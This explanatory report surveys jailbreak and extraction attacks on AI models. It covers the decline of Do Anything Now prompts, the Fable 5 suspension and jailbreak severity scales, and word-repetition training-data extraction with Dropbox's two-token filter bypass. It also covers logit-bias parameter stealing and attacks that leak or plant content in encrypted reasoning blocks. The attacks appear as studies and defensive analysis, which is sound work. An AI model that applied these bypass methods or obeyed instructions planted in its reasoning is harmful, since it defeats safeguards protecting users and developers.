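In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happened to handwritten jailbreaks after a developer acted. They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of these succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. The researchers also found 28 accounts that had kept refining their jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days.

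The researchers then tried 55 of the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, using questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbade:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, but most failed in November. The first column is high because the questions covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which the model often discussed without a jailbreak. By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with a well-known jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly.

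The November version also refused to work out 1 + 1 when the question came with one of the jailbreaks that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI might have added a safeguard without announcing it. If so, the safeguard was probably reacting to the text of the jailbreak, because the question was harmless.

Such a safeguard should be easy to avoid by changing the text, and it partly was. The researchers reworded the prompts automatically or added spelling mistakes, and usually needed fewer than ten tries to beat a prompt's previous success rate. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. That recovered at most about half of what the jailbreaks had lost since June, and was still no better than asking without a jailbreak. But an attacker would use the best prompt, and spelling mistakes raised the best prompt's success rate from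 47.7% to 85.7%.

OpenAI's change also failed to stop some less popular jailbreaks. Three prompts from smaller online communities still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version.

Adding a separate filter didn't solve the problem either. Shen and colleagues tested three filters available at the time. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the success rate of the most effective jailbreak prompt by 43 percentage points, but it lowered the average across all prompts by only nine. The other two filters lowered both figures by about three points or less. All three were general filters for harmful content, so these results are a poor guide to how well classifiers built to stop jailbreaks would work.

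The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks and LMSYS. Only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time the researchers submitted their paper. OpenAI may therefore have made its November change for other reasons, such as having seen the same prompts on Reddit.

### Old jailbreaks on the models of 2026

Many jailbreaks from 2023 now hardly work on Anthropic's models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks on three of these models using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

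| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | Not tested |
| Search through many rewordings | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates include ciphers and "Do Anything Now"-style role-play, which Shen and colleagues' paper is named after. Out of almost 47,000 attempts with these templates on each model, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Attacks that changed their wording in response to the model succeeded far more often, even without a human expert guiding them.

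The newest of the three, Fable 5.1, did worst on the two attacks that all three models faced. Some of the difference from Fable 5 may come from Franco's use of a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Still, the success rate of a single persuasive rewording was 18 times higher than on Fable 5, which is a large gap for the newer attack model to explain. A developer can't assume that a jailbreak fixed in one version will stay fixed in the next, so it makes sense to keep every reported jailbreak and retest it before each release.

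Fable 5 also did well partly because it often gave no answer. During the search attacks, it replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that received a reply, the search succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Not answering is a good response to a harmful request, but Franco tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show how many harmless ones Fable 5 would also have left unanswered.

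Other studies have found old attacks more effective. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models from several families. Twenty of the attacks worked at least half the time on six or more of the models, and the strongest worked over 90% of the time on as many as eight. This doesn't necessarily contradict Franco, who tested only Anthropic's models. Also, a published attack can be a method for writing new prompts, so a developer who has blocked last year's prompts may still be vulnerable to it.

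Outside researchers also can't retest jailbreaks they have never seen. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, testers at the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes, and published papers. Most came from experienced people who had attacked deployed safeguards. All 28 are fixed templates, and 19 use ciphers. The near-zero results for Franco's public templates may therefore not apply to private templates that experts developed against current safeguards.

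Success rates are also hard to compare between studies because researchers define success differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JailMeter* that some researchers count any answer without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, while others ask whether the answer is harmful or breaks a company's policy. Under the first test, even a rambling, useless answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Huang and colleagues count only complete answers to the original question. Their automated judge, which applies this standard, agreed with human labels on 97% of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini.

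Franco's judges also disagreed with each other. Of the answers that reached the panel, Google's Gemini rated 20% as harmful and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% as harmful. Franco used the same five judges throughout, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages.

### 0din's count of 11

0din runs a bug bounty for jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) says that 0din tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model. By 0din's count, 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 at launch. Hall credits Anthropic for the improvement but argues from the remaining 11 that companies need to test models systematically. 0din sells a scanner that does this kind of testing.

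The counts are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the catalogue. Eleven successes out of 150 would mean that 7% of old jailbreaks still worked, whereas 11 out of 5,000 would be about 0.2%. Hall also doesn't explain what 0din counts as a success or how many times it tried each jailbreak. If a jailbreak only had to work once in 20 attempts, the count would be much higher than if it had to work reliably.

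Less testing may also partly explain the fall from 91 to 11. Hall says both that 0din completed its run before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and that the suspension cut the testing short. If 0din had time to try only some of the requests or repeat only some of the attempts, Fable 5 would look safer than it was. Hall treats 11 as a minimum for this reason. The article also attributes the suspension to a jailbreak that had spread online, while Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers.

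To verify the figures, 0din could give an independent tester its catalogue, its harmful requests and the full answers from all three models. The tester could then check that each model faced the same attacks the same number of times, and judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Knowing which of the jailbreaks Anthropic had already received would also help, since a developer should do better on those. In Franco's study, Fable 5 also resisted old templates better than Opus 4.8, which supports the direction of the last change in 0din's figures.

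Even a verified count would show only how well Fable 5 resists old attacks. Each jailbreak in the catalogue worked on an earlier model, and attackers had only just begun looking for new ones that work on Fable 5.

### Prizes for breaking current safeguards

Prize challenges can test a model against new attacks, because experienced people try to break it while it is in use. OpenAI's biology bounties do this. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions of the first challenge, but the GPT-5.5 challenge had only five, so a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would not be directly comparable with one for the earlier models.

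In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and offered it for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The April prize was for the first person to clear all five questions, so the new offer for GPT-5.5 could mean either that nobody had managed it or that OpenAI had paid a winner, changed its safeguards and invited people to try again. Participants can't say which happened because of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement.

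Without revealing any dangerous prompts, OpenAI could publish how many people took part in each round, how many hours they spent and how many full and partial jailbreaks they found. Outsiders could then compare one round with the next. The hours matter because a challenge that nobody won after 20 hours of work is much weaker evidence than one that nobody won after 2,000.

In 2026, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the kind of attack that Zou and colleagues published, and suggested that its Constitutional Classifiers were relevant. He noted that the company still says nobody has found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos, the model that Fable 5 is built on. Even if that is right, narrower jailbreaks may still draw out one dangerous answer, though not a whole class of them.

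### When a fix only raises the cost

A fix can be worth having even if some attackers get past it. Suppose a jailbreak works on half of all attempts, and a new classifier reduces this to one in 200. An attacker who needed two attempts on average now needs 200. If the developer also closes accounts after 20 suspicious requests, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before losing the account. Opening another account takes time and gives the developer more chances to notice. For Fable 5, Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls and monitoring.

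Franco found that successful attacks usually worked within one or two rounds of rewriting, and that further rounds added little. The safeguards therefore barely slowed the attacker on some requests but held up well against this method on others. An average success rate hides this difference, so even a low average could include a request for a dangerous weapon that was easy to get through.

Franco also argues that at millions of interactions a day, success rates like these would produce a steady stream of harmful answers. But these rates apply only to conversations in which someone attacks the model, and most users don't.

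Someone might spend a week finding a new jailbreak, but once they post it, thousands of people can copy it in seconds. Blocking the posted text helps, even though it doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because many of those people won't know how to change the prompt so that it works again. But the developer has to act quickly, and the prompt that Shen and colleagues found had been online for more than 240 days.

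## What happens when developer and reporter disagree about severity?

A developer usually decides how severe a reported jailbreak is, and a reporter who disagrees can do little except argue or publish. In June 2026, the US government intervened in such a disagreement over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, while officials considered it a threat to national security, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

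### The first claim

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers that screen for dangerous requests on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a classifier blocks a request, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

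Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what were supposedly the model's internal instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny hadn't jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. It said some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information that anyone could find. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but hadn't bypassed the separate classifiers. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous material.

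Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse dangerous requests, so talking it out of a refusal defeats one safeguard. But Anthropic reserved the word for techniques that defeat its core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes the opposite view, that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. By 30 June, Anthropic was using the word more loosely, describing the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far as "minor", meaning that they got past the classifiers only for requests that were very unlikely to be harmful. It didn't say whether that included Pliny's.

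Anthropic should be able to tell from its logs whether Fable 5 wrote the answers, but outsiders have only the company's account and Pliny's screenshots.

### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

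The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they did this by presenting a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those in the United States and many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so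 it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 at about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### How serious was the flaw?

The technique got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards would normally have blocked. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about how much it mattered and whether Anthropic took it seriously enough.

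Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and says that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed none of the capabilities that set Mythos apart.

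Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that AI models need to be able to answer them. Unlike most commentators, she could judge Amazon's report directly because Anthropic had shown it to her, but this also meant that one side of the dispute had chosen her to read it.

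The government's case comes mostly from unnamed people. One source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness." The source said the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. An administration official said other models weren't national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

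The official's remark may explain why Anthropic's tests didn't reassure the government. Anthropic compared what Fable 5 had produced with what weaker models could produce, but officials seem to have worried about what else Fable 5 could do if somebody got past its safeguards. Even if weaker models could produce the same output, somebody who got past the safeguards might still be able to use Fable 5 for something more dangerous.

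Anthropic replies that the technique got only into its classifiers' safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. The best test would be to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic doesn't say how many harder targets it tried, if any. Amazon hasn't publicly supplied evidence to the contrary. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

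The exploit code is harder to reconcile with "routine defensive cybersecurity work". In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find counts as low-risk. Developing exploits counts as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The code in Amazon's report may have been too simple to help an attacker, but it appears to be a kind that Anthropic meant to block.

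### What did the repair achieve?

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. If the flaw was as minor as the company says, the classifier added little security for the inconvenience it caused. The extra false alarms are unsurprising if the technique looked like a request to fix code, since programmers often make such requests.

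The benefit looks even smaller because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse, but if it answers, someone who tries Amazon's technique could get much the same result.

The repair would make more sense as a precaution. Perhaps the technique, or a variation on it, could have got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did. If so, the flaw was potentially more serious than the examples in the report, and the government had some reason to worry. Anthropic may also have still thought the flaw trivial and fixed it because officials wanted a fix before lifting the controls. Either way, the repair doesn't prove that the flaw was severe.

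The repair gives some support to the complaint that Anthropic should have acted sooner. The company had a working classifier within 18 days of the order, so it was able to address the flaw. But Amazon called the government only two days after the launch, and it isn't clear from public accounts when Anthropic first saw the report. Anthropic couldn't reasonably have trained and tested a new classifier in the 90 minutes it says it had, but it could have paused access, as the government wanted.

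Some coverage also overstates how far outsiders have confirmed the repair. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

The Resilient Cyber article says that while writing it, its author asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks, and the classifiers blocked the request and switched him to Opus 4.8. The article doesn't say whether the new classifier was responsible, and Anthropic had already made the safety margin unusually wide at launch.

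### A scale for severity

The dispute also led to talks about how to rate jailbreaks. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at first refused to withdraw Fable 5, arguing that the flaws were limited and that no model can be completely immune to jailbreaks. In later calls, Anthropic executives, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross agreed that the government had no clear way to assess such incidents. Anthropic then sent researchers to the Commerce Department to work on patches and common rules.

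In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The draft explains what earns a high or low score on each of the four axes:

- **Capability gain** over existing tools gets the top score of 4 if the output is at an expert's level, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
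- **Breadth** scores zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** scores higher the less work and skill with language models an attacker needs after learning the technique.
- **Discoverability** gets the full score if the technique is public. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. An assessor can raise a calculated level but not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

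In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak finds the vulnerability in December 2021, when no other tool can, so capability gain is high. Breadth is zero if the technique finds nothing else, and scores on the other two axes depend on how much work the attack takes and who knows about the technique. The assessor could raise the level even if the total is modest, because the draft lists a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason for raising it.

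Today the same jailbreak rates CJS-0, and the assessor doesn't go on to the other three axes. Amazon's report would probably get the same rating if Anthropic is right that weaker models can do everything in it. So the jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 might have rated zero on a scale that Anthropic proposed just after the suspension ended. The scale makes the comparison with existing tools decisive, and that comparison was Anthropic's main argument in the dispute. It is still sensible to measure, but the scale isn't an independent way to settle the dispute.

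### Who does the scoring?

Anthropic's draft doesn't require an independent assessor, so a developer could rate reports about its own model. The ban on lowering a calculated rating doesn't help much, because the developer can set capability gain to zero at the start and never calculate the rest.

That first score can require a lot of judgment. For an unfamiliar vulnerability, somebody has to test other models and decide what counts as a fair test. A weak model might spot a fault when shown the right 20 lines of code but miss the same fault in a 200,000-line program. Anthropic named the models it tested against Amazon's report but didn't say how much help the models had or how many attempts they needed.

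Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to developers grading their own work. They support the CJS scale but want reporters to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to count the case in published statistics. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to do the grading.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. The article suggests that OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, would be a better owner because it is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not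 remove it.

The discoverability score gives reporters an awkward incentive to publish. A jailbreak can score zero on that axis while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, then get the maximum score once she posts it online. This is reasonable as a measure of urgency, but a researcher who thinks a developer has underrated her finding could raise its rating by publishing it, unless the developer has scored its capability gain at zero.

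Anthropic has made it easier to report flaws privately. When it announced Fable 5's return, it launched a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological jailbreaks is much more restrictive, but the new programme pays nothing.

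Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to a power grid, it promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. Because this promise depends on the severity rating, a reporter who can't challenge the rating has little ability to hold Anthropic to the promise.

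### What if every model has the same flaw?

Measuring capability gain against existing tools helps developers spend their limited time on jailbreaks that give attackers something new. If an attacker can download a model that will do the same job without a jailbreak, blocking the jailbreak achieves little.

This reasoning causes a problem when several developers use it at once. If three companies' models can all help write the same piece of malware after a simple jailbreak, each company can point to the other two and rate the severity of its own jailbreak at zero. Attackers would lose the help if all three fixed their models, but on this scale no company has an urgent reason to go first. This objection doesn't apply if a freely downloadable model can also help write the malware, because nobody can recall the copies.

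Models differ enough for the choice of baseline to matter. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports running the same attacks on four frontier models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest, across chemical, biological, nuclear, cyber and other threats, and none in the two strongest. If the weakest models set the baseline, a developer with strong safeguards could rate the severity of a new jailbreak at zero because its competitors' safeguards are poor.

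0DIN, the jailbreak bounty company, rates a flaw higher when many models share it. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a formula with a maximum of 10, with up to four points for the share of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak affects and the rest for how easily it adapts to other subjects and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on every major chatbot could therefore rate high with 0DIN and zero on Anthropic's scale. Someone who wants to warn the whole industry would probably prefer 0DIN's score, while a developer deciding what to fix first might prefer Anthropic's.

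Neither number describes what the jailbroken model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Software security has had the same problem with CVSS scores, which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The article recounts how the US agency CISA replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies.

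### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had released a similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware calls the scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though it couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework.

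The Forum kept the four axes under slightly different names, and assessors score each from zero to three. They combine capability gain and scope into a measure of severity, and ease of deployment and discovery into a measure of likelihood. Capability gain still matters most, and the baseline still moves as other tools improve. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. It gets the top score for scope if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

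According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum also said that developers should handle a jailbreak rated zero through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings, rather than ignore it or treat it as harmless. That would be better than closing a report as "informational" and forgetting about it, as long as the developer's usual policies cover jailbreaks, which many developers' policies exclude.

The framework covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't help with a disagreement about a chemical weapons jailbreak. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test this first version on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December. The Forum advises people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime, so a reporter who disputes a developer's assessment still has no finished scale to cite.

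## How do developers respond to extraction attacks?

In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could produce the same output. Developers can rarely say this when someone reports an extraction attack, because these attacks often take something only the developer has, such as a model's parameters or the reasoning it hides from users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all changed their products after such reports, but they have mostly closed the route the attacker used and left the material the attacker wanted inside the system.

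### The word that ChatGPT repeated

Language models memorise some of the text they train on. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted some of this text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes began to print other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. Some contained ordinary people's personal information.

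Much of this text came from the public web, but ChatGPT may still have revealed some that was no longer public. Someone who deleted a page after OpenAI copied it can't delete the text from the model.

The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published their findings 90 days later, on 28 November. OpenAI made two visible changes. ChatGPT began warning users who asked it to repeat a word forever that they might be breaking OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also added a filter to its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, that refused prompts repeating the same token many times.

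It is unclear whether OpenAI also changed its written terms. The headline of 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* calls the request "Now a Terms of Service Violation", which suggests a new rule, but the article's first sentence describes only a flag on the request. The flag is good evidence that OpenAI added a warning, but OpenAI could have done so without rewriting its terms, for example by deciding that an existing clause already covered the request.

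In a post accompanying their paper, Nasr and colleagues distinguish the exploit from the vulnerability. The exploit is the request to repeat a word, which OpenAI can easily filter out or train the model to refuse. Blocking that request does not fix the vulnerability, which is that ChatGPT has memorised a lot of its training data.

Removing memorised text is much harder. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so a developer can delete duplicate pages before training, but this helps only the next model. The developer can also compare each answer with the training data and block long exact matches. That would work however the attacker worded the prompt, but an answer with a few words changed might get past the check, and the check could also block legitimate requests for exact text, such as a Bible verse.

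### Dropbox tries two tokens

Dropbox uses OpenAI's models in its products and tests them as part of its security reviews. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how Dropbox's engineers found a gap in the new filter. The filter looked for a single repeated token, as in the published attack, so they tried repeating a two-token string.

On 4 January 2024, the API rejected a prompt with a single repeated token. On 8 January, GPT-3.5 accepted a two-token string repeated 2,048 times and replied with part of the manual for a programming tool. Four passages, totaling 112 tokens, matched the published manual almost exactly, which is far too many tokens for a coincidence. On 9 January, the engineers repeated a different two-token phrase 12,000 times, and GPT-4 printed 12 verses from the Book of Genesis. This result was less reliable because the same phrase didn't always produce the passage.

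Neither text was sensitive, but the tests showed that the model could still output memorised text despite the filter. They also showed the same problem in GPT-4, which Nasr and colleagues hadn't covered.

Dropbox reported its findings on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days, confirmed that both models had a training data extraction vulnerability, and had widened the filter by 29 January. It let Dropbox publish on 19 March, 55 days after the report. OpenAI responded quickly and cooperatively, but it had again blocked a kind of prompt and left the memorised text in place. To show that the wider filter worked, Breitenbach and Wood retested the string that had produced the manual. This test doesn't show how the filter handles longer or less regular repetitions.

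Researchers also found that GPT-4 would repeat a short phrase for over ten minutes. An attacker could use such requests to waste OpenAI's computing power or run up another company's bill. OpenAI introduced a time limit but didn't confirm that the repetition was a bug. The limit may also have made extraction harder, since the model has to repeat itself many times before it starts to recite training data.

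It isn't clear whether OpenAI used the original 90 days to prepare. Breitenbach and Wood say in one place that OpenAI added the first filter after Nasr and colleagues published, and in another that the filter was already there by the time of publication.

### Recovering a layer of the model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), the researchers used ordinary features of the API to calculate some of a model's parameters. A word filter wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the requests contained no telltale text.

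To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Its last step is to take an internal list of numbers, *x*, which represents the text so far, and multiply it by a large table of parameters, *W*. The result is the list of scores, *z*:

*z* = *Wx*

Suppose *x* has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The model calculates all 50,000 scores from the same 2,000 numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. If *x* had two numbers and the vocabulary had three tokens, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. Someone who collected enough points could see that they lie on a plane and work out how it is tilted. An attacker can use the same method on a real model to find how many numbers are in *x* and recover *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

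The APIs didn't publish the full list of scores. OpenAI's showed probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also had a feature called logit bias, which let users raise or lower any token's score. The researchers used logit bias to make other tokens appear among those few, then used the probabilities shown to work out the tokens' original scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. It showed that the list of numbers passed to that layer has 1,024 entries in Ada and 2,048 in Babbage. The researchers also found the length of this list in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000. The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a copy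 of GPT-3.5 Turbo with it alone.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing in March 2024, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One defence the paper recommends is to let users set a bias or see probabilities, but not both in the same request.

Such a limit is harder to get around than a filter on repeated words because it withholds information that the calculation needs, and rewording the request doesn't bring that information back. But the scores still have the same mathematical structure, and an attacker who can only set biases can still learn about them by watching which token the model picks, although this takes many more queries.

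This limit also affects honest users more than the word filter does, since few people need a prompt that repeats the same word thousands of times. For example, a company might use a model to sort customers' emails into "urgent" and "routine". With both features, the company could restrict the model to those two answers and see how confident it was in each. With only one feature at a time, the company can restrict the answers or see the probabilities, but it can't see the probabilities for the restricted answers. Researchers who study how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy have the same problem.

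### An early warning about hidden reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide this text and show users a summary, partly to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the developer's model's output. Reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it contains the steps as well as the answer.

The developers' APIs still send the full reasoning, encrypted, to the customer's software. The software returns the encrypted block with the next message, so the model can continue its reasoning without the developer having to store the conversation.

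Cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend testing these blocks and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). He found that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected any block he had altered but accepted an unaltered one in a different conversation, even on another account. In one test, after GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, he copied the block into a new conversation on a second account, and the number came up there. He concluded that each company was probably using one key for all its customers.

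Green couldn't turn this into a serious attack. When he told a model to keep something secret, it mostly did so, even after he had moved the block. He had more success when he asked a model to do a long calculation if one digit of a secret was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same either way, but the amount of reasoning the model did revealed the digit. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the method doesn't involve reading the block.

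Green reported both findings through the companies' bug bounties. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable and published his findings in May 2026. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other conversations or accounts before somebody found a harmful use for them.

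### "Stolen Thoughts"

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) describes moving blocks containing a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. Strong models are generally better at refusing to reveal their reasoning, but the weaker model could read the same blocks and was easier to jailbreak, so the researchers could get it to copy out the stronger model's reasoning. The paper reports that this worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026.

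The difficulty of the attack varied across the three developers. One fixed prompt was enough for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needed several prompts and repeated attempts. The researchers estimate that an attacker could decode 10,000 blocks for about $720 at Haiku's prices.

The researchers did not have the original text, so they checked each copy's length against the length that companies report for billing. Across 120 programming problems per model, the typical copy was as long as the original, and between 82% and 89% of the copies were within 5% of the right length. A copy of the right length can still contain mistakes, but these results make it unlikely that the weaker models were just writing summaries.

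The flaw also put customers at risk. Programmers often publish records of their sessions with AI assistants, including encrypted blocks they can't read themselves. Panfilov and colleagues decoded the blocks in 6,708 public sessions and found sensitive information in 328 of the sessions (4.9%). Real users' sessions contained 704 sensitive items, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords, and 64 of the 704 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some users had asked the assistant to remove private details before they shared the session, and the assistant had listed those details in its hidden reasoning.

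An attacker could also plant instructions in a block. If someone else resumed the session, the model would treat the instructions as its own earlier reasoning, and the victim could not read them.

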